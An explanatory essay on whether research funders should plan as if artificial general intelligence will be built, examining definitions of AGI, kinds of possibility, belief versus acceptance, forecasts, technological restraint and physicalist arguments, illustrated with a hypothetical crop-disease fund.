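# Whether to plan research as if artificial general intelligence will be built

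## What does it mean to plan research as if AGI will be built?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Several companies are trying to build one, and since September 2026 some industry leaders have said that it is already here. Universities, charities and governments have to decide what research to fund over the next ten or twenty years, and the value of much of that research depends on whether AGI arrives while the work is under way. One argument about how they should decide, the possibility argument, is that AGI is possible because neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, and that researchers should therefore plan as if someone will build it. The terms "AGI", "possible" and "plan as if" each have more than one meaning, and how good the argument looks depends heavily on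 which meanings one chooses.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this as one of many definitions that suit the people who wrote them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, uses a similar definition. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", a more demanding standard that requires machines to outperform people at every task.

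Other definitions do not refer to the labour market. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) compares several. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet defined it by how well a system generalises and picks up new skills, and Pei Wang defined it as adaptation with limited resources. Bennett proposes an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments. This last definition is useful for planning research because it describes a machine that could do the planned work itself.

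Even the phrase "human-level" is imprecise. *The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 paper, objects that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to add them up. This is a serious fault in a mathematical definition, but it matters less in a plan, where a rough comparison is enough if the planner says which people and which work are being compared.

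Evidence does little to settle whether AGI has been built when its definition is open, as the events of autumn 2026 show. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. It scored 99.9% when the testers used a set-up that kept its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind the test cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

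Experts who accept these results still disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, replied that a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn. A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an earlier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what that model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

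The choice of definition changes the planning question. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI has existed for a few years, but knowing this barely helps a funder predict what machines will do in their field. By a strict definition, AGI may be generations away. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey whose median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than its median date for high-level machine intelligence. The broad definition, a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is good enough here because such a system could do research.

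### Four senses of "possible"

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature also allow it, and technically possible if people also have the knowledge to make it or could work it out with the means at hand. It is practically possible if they could also find the money, time and will. Each sense is narrower than the one before. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an example of each in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, though he used them to make other points.

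A computer with an unlimited store of memory is logically possible. Turing saw no theoretical difficulty in one, though he noted that only a finite amount of the store can have been built at any time. A manufactured material indistinguishable from human skin is physically possible, since skin itself exists, but in 1950 no chemist claimed to be able to make one. The Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, was arguably technically possible. Turing credits Babbage with all the essential ideas, but Babbage never finished the machine. Turing thought it was not a very attractive prospect at the time, because it would have been faster than a human calculator but about a hundred times slower than the electronic computer at Manchester. The Manchester computer was practically possible, since it was already running.

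"Possible in principle" covers only logical and physical possibility. A sound argument that brains are physical systems and that computers can imitate physical systems would show that AGI is possible in this sense, like the artificial skin. A funder needs to know how likely AGI is to be built, as the Manchester computer was, and by when.

### Believing a claim and accepting it

The director of a research fund can plan around AGI without being convinced that it will come. This relies on a distinction between belief and acceptance, whose best-known form comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when one considers it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of reasoning and acting from it as a premise, for a particular purpose, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Acceptance is voluntary,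 unlike belief. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of the trial while privately thinking the client guilty.

Michael Bratman (1992) gives an everyday example in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*. Someone planning a large building job must decide whether to do it all at once or in two stages. The carpenter, the plumber and the others can each give only a range of likely prices. Unsure of having enough money, the planner takes for granted that every price will be at the top of its range, and works out on that basis whether the whole job is affordable. If a friend offered a bet on the actual total, the planner would reason differently and presumably name a lower figure.

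Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* gives a second case, from American football, with a different kind of reason for accepting something. The captain of a defending team has to guess the next play. A run through the middle seems most likely, so the captain lines up the defence to stop it, without feeling sure. The captain accepts what is most probable, whereas the person with the building job accepts something rather improbable, because running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over. People who plan as if AGI will be built may be reasoning in either way. Showing that AGI is possible isn't enough for either, since the captain's reasoning requires evidence that AGI is highly probable, and the builder's requires evidence that one of the two possible mistakes would be much worse than the other.

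Bratman also lists ways in which acceptance differs from belief. Acceptance can reasonably vary from one context to another, it can depend on practical considerations, and a person can adopt it at will. The things a person accepts in different contexts also do not have to be consistent with each other, as beliefs should be. A funder can therefore hedge by designing one programme on the premise that AGI will arrive and another on the premise that it will not, without the contradiction its directors would face if they believed both.

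There are limits to which premises a person can reasonably plan on. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) points out that nobody can seriously reason and act on the premise that gravity does not apply to them. Someone whose credence in rain (their degree of confidence, as a probability) is somewhere between 10% and 80% would usually be irrational to plan on 1%. Switching back and forth between premises also defeats the purpose of accepting one, which is to get on with deciding. But Lennertz allows that one may accept a probability instead of a flat claim, so a funder can plan on a definite chance that AGI will be built without assuming that it will or won't be.

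Not everyone thinks that acceptance is a separate state of mind. In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri argues that ordinary beliefs and goals fully explain the building job. The planner believes that top prices are unlikely but possible, wants very much to stay out of financial trouble, and so budgets with care. This seems right about that case. If Paglieri is correct, "we are accepting that AGI will be built" is shorthand for some credence together with some view of what is at stake, and it is fair and useful to ask anyone who says it for both. The word "acceptance" is still useful where many people have to work from one premise, as in a research programme, whatever each of them privately expects.

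Planning research as if AGI will be built resembles routine military planning. Sarma and colleagues note that military planners may disagree about how probable a contingency is, but they prepare a response without waiting for agreement. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and in need of preparation. Plausible scenarios must be more than physically possible, since planners do not prepare for every possible war.

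### Conjecture as a guide to research

The field of artificial intelligence began with an unproved premise. On 31 August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for ten people to work at Dartmouth College for a summer. They wrote in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the study would proceed "on the basis of the conjecture" that any feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

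The conjecture concerns what is possible in principle, so by itself it gave no reason to expect results in a summer. The proposers judged separately what was practical. They thought that existing computers might well have too little speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the larger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They hoped only for a significant advance on one or more of a list of problems that included language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and forming abstractions. The list also included a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, which would have been worth having even if the conjecture were false, so the plan's value did not depend entirely on the conjecture.

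Turing had defended this way of working five years earlier. He rejected the view that scientists move only from one established fact to the next. "Conjectures are of great importance since they suggest useful lines of research", he wrote, and they do no harm as long as everyone can tell them from proved facts. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He conjectured that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this, and said the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

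Turing then asked what steps to take in the meantime, and his answer is a small piece of research planning. He guessed that a machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits to play the imitation game satisfactorily. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a much simpler program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. He did not know whether to begin with an abstract activity such as chess or with sense organs and spoken English, and recommended trying both. Taking the conjecture as a premise helped him see that the obvious method was too slow and led him to look for another.

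Turing believed his conjecture as well as accepting it as a working premise, and the Dartmouth group may have believed theirs. But both are limited precedents, because these were people who wanted to work on thinking machines and chose a premise for their own research, and the Dartmouth group committed only one summer to it. Asking a whole country's scientists to adopt the premise, or committing ten years of somebody else's money to it, is a larger step.

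### Three decisions, and a fund that has to choose

The advice to plan research as if AGI will be built may apply to any of three decisions. The first is whether to try to build AGI. The second is whether to study in advance how to make it safe and how it would affect economies and governments. The third, for people in other fields such as soil science or history, is whether to change their work because AGI could soon do part of it.

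These decisions depend on different premises. Trying to build AGI makes sense only if the goal is both reachable and worth reaching. Studying its dangers requires only a fair chance that somebody will succeed, and researchers who think nobody should build AGI may have the strongest reason to study them. A soil scientist planning a project needs to know whether AGI will arrive before the project ends and whether it will be good at soil science.

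An objection to one decision therefore often doesn't apply to the others. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the word creates a false appearance of agreement about goals, and that vague goals lead to experiments whose claims nobody can properly test. They want the field to pursue many specific goals instead. This is a good case against making AGI the purpose of AI research, but a person could accept all of it and still study what happens if the companies pursuing AGI succeed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recall the decades in which the field neglected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which today's systems depend, while industry committed fully to expert systems. That history is a reason not to base all research on one premise, including the premise that AGI will not arrive.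 Hanna and Bender make a different objection, that talk of AGI helps technology executives collect billions in investment and avoid accountability. That is a reason to look hard at who is asking for the money, but it doesn't settle whether machines will soon be able to do a soil scientist's work.

Suppose a charitable fund has two proposals for ten-year research programmes on crop diseases and can afford only one. The first would gather field samples, measurements and records in a form that machines can use, far more than scientists in the field could ever analyse. This would be useful mainly if AGI arrives in time to analyse them. The other would train plant pathologists and pay them to study the diseases one at a time. That would be worthwhile mainly if AGI does not arrive, because otherwise machines could redo much of the analysis in a fraction of the time.

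For this fund, "AGI" has to mean at least a system that can do a plant pathologist's intellectual work, and "will be built" has to mean built early enough in the ten years to matter. Its directors may have no settled belief about either, but they still have to spend the money. The training programme depends on an assumption about AGI just as much as the collection does, even though it looks like the cautious choice because it resembles what the fund has always done.

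## Does it follow from AGI being possible that it will be built?

The directors of the crop-disease fund might hope to settle their choice by reasoning from what is possible to what will happen. Set out in steps, the possibility argument looks like this:

1. AGI is possible in principle.
2. People can achieve whatever is possible in principle if they put in enough effort.
3. People will put in enough effort to achieve AGI.
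4. Nothing will stop them.
5. So someone will build AGI, and researchers should plan for it.

If the four premises are true, someone will build AGI, but not necessarily within the fund's ten years. The advice to plan for it also depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether AGI is possible, but the argument that it will be built depends most on the premise that people will put in enough effort. If "enough" means however much it takes, for however long, then enough effort brings success almost by definition, but it is far from obvious that people will keep going through any expense and any number of failures. If it means an amount people might well spend, such as a few trillion dollars over a few decades, then the claim that enough effort brings success is a guess about how hard the problem is, and the mere possibility of AGI hardly supports it.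 On both readings, someone who uses the argument has to show that people will really make as much effort as the task requires.

### Bostrom's conjecture and Chalmers' proviso

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a general version of the step from possible to actual. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

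Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is that general progress eventually makes even neglected technologies easy to develop. Funders can make a capability arrive sooner by paying for it. If they ignore it, people will still develop it eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route need very little effort. He accepts that the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop, however long they tried, or they might be able to develop it and never do so, even while other research continued. He also points out that people may not use a capability they have.

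The conjecture has no date, so AGI in the year 3000 would satisfy it. It is a claim about where technology ends up if research never stops, so a fund with ten years of money could accept it fully and still not know which programme to choose.

The philosopher David Chalmers was more explicit about what could prevent AGI from being built. *The Singularity* (2010) examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent ones. The argument's first premise is that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist "before long, absent defeaters". Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a defeater as anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention.

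Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow. If anything that prevented AI counted as a defeater, the premise would be trivially true. Under his definition, the premise is false if people try for five hundred years and never work out how to build AI, because ignorance of the method is not a defeater. He therefore has to argue separately that people will acquire the capacity, which he does mainly by considering whether they could emulate a brain.

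Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, when he discussed the subject with them, that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. His own credence that human-level AI would exist before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He could accept the premise and still hold these moderate views because "within centuries" and "absent defeaters" leave open both the timing and the chance of defeaters, which a planner has to estimate.

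### From one "possible" to two very different probabilities

One way to put them back is to give each step of the argument a probability. The invented figures below show two planners' estimates of the chance that someone will build AGI by the end of 2036, when the fund's ten years run out. Each figure is the chance that a step holds if all the steps above it hold, so multiplying the figures gives the chance that every step holds.

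| Step | Confident planner | Doubtful planner |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible in principle | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| An effort of a size people could afford would succeed by 2036 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| People make that effort | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Nothing stops them | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Someone builds AGI by 2036** | **0.76** | **0.09** |

Both planners are 99% sure that AGI is possible, but one puts the chance that it will be built at 76% and the other at about 9%. A proof that AGI is possible would raise the first estimate to 77% and leave the second at about 9%. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that AGI is possible, but otherwise agrees with the confident planner, should put the chance that it will be built at about 38%, roughly four times the doubtful planner's estimate. Once people are fairly sure that AGI is possible, further argument about whether it is possible barely affects the plan.

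The method is easy to abuse, because someone can split almost any prediction into ten steps, give each a reasonable-looking 80%, and end up at 11%. The steps also affect one another, since visible progress attracts money and may also lead to a ban, so each probability has to assume the earlier steps have happened. A single chain also covers only one route to AGI, so a planner who thinks there are several independent routes should arrive at a higher total.

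Some forecasters have given estimates for parts of the chain. In a July 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He and his colleagues put the chance of an international deal to slow AI down, of roughly the kind they recommend, at 5–20%. These estimates come from a single group that expects fast progress, but they cover things a planner needs to know.

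### Floridi's objection

In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that people who worry about AGI confuse two meanings of "could". Someone who feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, and the same person could be a butterfly dreaming of being human. Neither is contradictory, but only the risk of illness is a reason to cancel tomorrow's appointments. Floridi thinks true AI, by which he means machines like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is like the butterfly. He grants that it is logically possible but calls it "utterly implausible". He wrote that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about how their own brains work.

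Floridi had two further arguments against treating the progress of the time as a sign that AGI was coming. The first was that climbing to the top of a tree is not a first step towards the Moon, because the climber can go no further that way, and a program that parks a car may be similarly limited. The second was that rapid growth often levels off. He illustrated this with a joke from *The Economist*, which had calculated that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years if they kept gaining weight at their recent rate.

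He is right that logical possibility is no reason to expect anything, which defeats the crudest form of the possibility argument. But AGI has more in its favour than logical possibility, because human brains already do the work that AGI would have to do, while the butterfly has no such precedent.

Later developments have undermined Floridi's factual claim. He illustrated the state of AI with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in March 2016 after 16 hours because it had picked up racist abuse from users. He compared it to kitchen paper. GPT-6 Astra and its results on ARC-AGI-3 came ten years later. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander describes how coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, quickly took over in early 2026. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo as saying that critics of deep learning have named one barrier after another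 and that developers have got past each within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate for a barrier is the large amount of data these systems need to learn, which Bach also complained about.

None of this proves that current approaches will lead to AGI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But they were asked only about scaling up, not about AGI by any method, and they answered before the systems of 2026 existed. AGI now looks much more likely to be built than not.

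Floridi could reply that the new systems still have no intelligence. He expected machines to do more and more human tasks, and some that people cannot do, and he thinks this shows that a thing can act successfully without being intelligent. He may be right about that, but the fund only needs to know whether a machine can do a plant pathologist's work.

### Possible technologies that people left alone

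A technology can be possible and still not be built. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thinks people have chosen not to develop a great many possible technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) she writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines are useless, so nobody makes them. She thinks a kind of AI would belong with these useless machines if it would be disastrous for whoever built it and they knew this.

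Grace's more telling examples are of valuable technologies that people restricted or chose not to pursue. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed rules for it. Hardly anyone attempts to clone humans or alter their genes before birth. Countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though Grace thinks these technologies would make them more competitive. This last case counts against the West Point view that rivalry always overrides restraint.

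Sometimes a possible technology goes undeveloped for years even though nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans.

Penicillin and the vaccine trials eventually went ahead, so they fit Bostrom's conjecture quite well. Most of the cases on Grace's list are delays. But for a planner with a deadline, a long delay has the same effect as a permanent halt. The eleven years between Fleming's observation and the first serious work on the drug would have outlasted the crop-disease fund.

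AI Impacts has looked more closely at a few "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from three of these cases, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger had studied.

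One is geoengineering, here meaning deliberately cooling the planet. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Opponents then cite the lack of evidence that it is safe. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which US safety rules made about ten times more expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they also had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. The third is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

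Korzekwa points to the incentives of regulators, who take the blame if they approve something harmful and get little credit if they approve something good. The main weakness of his evidence, which he acknowledges, is that the benefits in these cases were spread over whole populations, and it isn't clear that any company or government could have kept enough of them to be strongly tempted. For example, a power company that replaces coal with nuclear cannot charge the public for cleaner air.

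### Money, rivalry and the talk of inevitability

AI is harder to resist in this respect because companies can charge for it. When Korzekwa wrote in 2023, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion, and Microsoft had just put $10 billion into OpenAI. Companies have since invested far more. Korzekwa also notes that a taboo works best on a young field, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. States now compete over AI too. The US government has treated a race with China as a reason to support its own companies, and Chinese developers have their own government's support.

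One of his conditions now favours restraint more than he expected. He thought the history of nuclear power would be a better guide to AI if powerful AI turned out to need large facilities and equipment that inspectors could track, but he worried that inspectors could not tell a data centre training a dangerous system from one updating a search engine. The most advanced systems do need enormous data centres. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large facilities that governments could require their owners to declare. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds a reason to act early, since regulators find it much easier to prevent an invention than to stop one from spreading.

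Money and rivalry make it likely that people will keep trying to build AGI, and make deliberate prevention less likely than it was for geoengineering, but they do not make AGI inevitable. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that developers benefit when people think it is. Talk of AGI, it argued, gives AI development "a veneer of inevitability", on the view that if one company does not build AGI, another will. This keeps investors paying for data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI is coming and will solve climate change, so the answer is to build more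 data centres.

Like Hanna and Bender's complaint about talk of AGI, this does not show that the belief is false. It still bears directly on the possibility argument, because the premise about effort is partly a claim about what investors and governments believe. They spend the money because they think AGI is coming, and their spending then becomes evidence that it is. The prediction and the investment figures are therefore not two independent reasons to expect AGI.

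The institute also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration started in the 1980s to make broad advances in AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field. It cost a billion dollars and did not meet its goals. The programme was tiny by current standards and had far weaker computers, so it is weak evidence about the chances of success today, but it does show that a government can believe in a goal, spend heavily on it and still not do enough to reach it.

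### Treating arrival as a choice

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which governments decide when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive. They describe its central proposal, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040.

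The deal has to work between countries that do not trust each other. As Alexander explains it, they would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They would then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. If nobody had solved that problem by 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely.

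Plan A concerns when to build superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project does not think people can hold it off for ever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander gives several reasons for not simply halting for fifty years. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. Either side might have hidden a small share of its chips, perhaps 1.5%, and after a decade or more of secret work that could be enough for a dangerous system. Chips and methods also improve, and once a university's computers could train such a system, inspecting large data centres would no longer help. The AI Futures Project also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which it regards as a serious option.

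Plan A delays superintelligence but allows AI that can match top human experts by the mid-2030s. That would count as AGI on the broad definition, and it would arrive within the crop-disease fund's ten years. A planner who has heard that governments might slow AI down therefore needs to know which capabilities they would delay. The group's published estimate of a 5–20% chance of a deal is of little use to the fund, because AGI might well arrive in time with or without the deal.

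### Plans that change the odds

A forecast of AGI, unlike a weather forecast, can affect whether the predicted event happens. Suppose that the doubtful planner in the table advises a government, and the government comes to believe that AGI is inevitable. It pays for more research and drops some restrictions it had been considering. If this raises the chance that people make the necessary effort from 0.6 to 0.8, and the chance that nothing stops them from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 9% to about 17%, even though nobody has discovered anything new about how hard AGI is.

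Warnings can work the same way. The AI Now Institute claims that people who speak about the existential risks of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up, by making its products seem all-powerful and by feeding the idea of a race with China. It doesn't measure this effect, and "as much as anyone" is hard to believe of people who don't build the systems, but the mechanism is real enough. Believing that nothing can stop AGI also removes some of the things that might have stopped it. Grace says that people worried about AI had for years dismissed the idea of slowing it down, so hardly anyone tried.

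A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Kokotajlo's group published a scenario, *AI 2027*, that ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and then proposed Plan A in the hope that governments would prevent both outcomes.

Preparing for AGI is different from hastening it, even though both begin from the premise that it may well arrive. Training larger models or lobbying for cheaper electricity for data centres brings the date forward, while studying how to support people who lose their jobs has little or no effect on it. Kokotajlo encourages engineers to develop devices that would let governments check what a data centre is doing. Only people who take powerful AI seriously would develop such devices, but the devices would make it easier to slow AI development.

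Safety research is not always clearly separate from work that advances AI. One objection to slowing AI that Grace has heard is that safety researchers learn a great deal by working on the most capable systems. Some of that work also makes the systems better products. A funder can at least ask whether a grant would bring AGI closer if nobody else changed their plans.

The crop-disease fund's directors can estimate the chance that AGI will be built and plan around it, much as they would plan around the climate, because neither of the fund's two programmes would have any real influence on that chance. The American and Chinese governments can't do this, because their own decisions do much to determine the chance. If they ask only how likely AGI is, they leave out the question of how likely they want it to be.

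## Does physicalism show that AGI is possible?

Both planners who estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 were 99% sure that it is possible in principle. People who feel this sure usually rely on physicalism, the view that everything is physical, minds included. If thinking is something that a physical brain does, it seems that some other physical thing could do it too. The writer Andy Masley reports in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* that 52% of professional philosophers accept physicalism or lean towards it, as do 60% of those who specialise in the mind.

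There are three well-known arguments from physicalism to the possibility of AGI, based on the existence of brains, the prospect of copying a brain in software, and a general principle about what computers can simulate. To reach a conclusion that is useful to a planner, each argument also needs some or all of three further claims: that computers can simulate the relevant physics, that people can obtain a usable model of what brains do, and that they can afford to run it.

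### The brain as a working example

Masley argues that, under the known laws of physics, nothing non-physical can affect physical things, so whatever in the brain affects behaviour must be a physical process. He defines a machine as anything physical that takes in information and turns it into outputs by following rules, even if the rules involve chance. The brain fits this definition, so at least one machine can do everything a brain can do, which means such a machine is possible in principle.

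If physicalism is true, this argument is sound, because whatever exists is possible. But its only example of a generally intelligent machine is the brain, which grows in an embryo, and nobody doubted that brains could exist. AGI is artificial, so the argument also needs the claim that people could make something with a brain's abilities. No known law of nature rules this out, and it would be odd if the laws allowed brains but prevented every way of making an equivalent. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that AGI is possible in the minimal sense that the laws of nature allow it. Masley claims no more than that. He adds that the argument does not show that the brain is a computer, and that reproducing its abilities might take thousands of years and a kind of science that nobody can yet imagine.

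Chalmers takes the same example a little further, arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. He also lists several possible objections, such as that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. The existence of people is poor evidence against the luck objection, since nobody would be around to ask the question on a planet where intelligence had not evolved. Still, it is hard to dismiss the point that evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of the brain.

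### Copying a brain in software

Chalmers' other argument is about emulation, by which he means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate it before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it. To support the premise that the brain is a machine, Chalmers points out that every organ of the body seems to consist of parts that obey laws. The last premise, that emulating the brain would produce AI, is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. An emulation that behaves like a person counts as intelligent whether or not it is conscious.

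The premise about capacity is the difficult one, and physicalism does not establish it. One of Chalmers's two reasons for it is that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore simulate anything made of them. Some opponents deny this, including the mathematician Roger Penrose, who thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI does not have to be a computer. If brains exploit unusual processes, people could build devices that exploit them too. This reply preserves the possibility of AI, but it does not show that AGI can be built with computers, which all the companies now trying to build it are using.

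His other reason, which is a forecast, is that biology and computing keep advancing, with no apparent limit that would prevent emulation. In 2010 he reported that most neuroscientists thought the published dates for emulating a whole brain were too optimistic. To emulate a particular brain, someone would have to record its structure, work out which details matter and build a computer able to run the result.

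An emulation might also be less useful than it sounds. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. For the crop-disease fund, emulating a plant pathologist would be like hiring another one, although the emulation might run on faster hardware or in many copies.

### Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, is more confident. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in abridged form, he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal. He argued that a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate whatever the laws of physics make an object do, to any level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does.

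People often call the idea behind this argument the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, but it makes a different claim from the Church–Turing thesis. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing were interested in what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Turing observed that such a person can recognise only a limited number of symbols, can take in only so many at a glance, and needs only a finite number of states of mind. He showed that a very simple machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, could do the same work. The Church–Turing thesis is that such a "Turing machine" can do every calculation that a person could do in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Church's and Turing's reasons for believing this give no support to claims about simulating physical systems such as brains.

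Half a century later, Deutsch (1985) proposed the physical claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*: "a universal model computing machine operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. A simulation is perfect if, under some program, no experiment on the computer's inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the real system. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, that movement depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the movement can be written in a finite space.

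A Turing machine cannot do this for the systems of classical physics. The angle of a pendulum can take any value in a continuous range, and there are more such values than possible inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. Later writers kept the ordinary computer but no longer required the simulation to be perfect. This produced a third claim, named after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram.

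| Claim | What it covers | Machine | Accuracy | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | Calculations a person could do by rote | Turing machine | Exact | Widely accepted |
| Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, as stated in 1985 | Every finite physical system | Universal quantum computer | Perfect | Conjecture about physics |
| Deutsch–Wolfram thesis | Every finite physical system | Turing machine | As close as one likes | Open question |

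The claim in the bottom row is the one that matters for AGI on ordinary computers. Quantum computers do not expand what machines can compute. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, but the time it needs grows exponentially.

### Is the physics of a brain computable?

Deutsch later wrote that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s (quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong). In his 1985 paper, he more modestly calls the principle an empirical claim with the same standing as other principles of physics, such as the conservation of energy. Physicists gain confidence in it when their well-tested theories obey it, and would have to give it up if one did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he asserted the full power of the universal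 quantum computer without proof.

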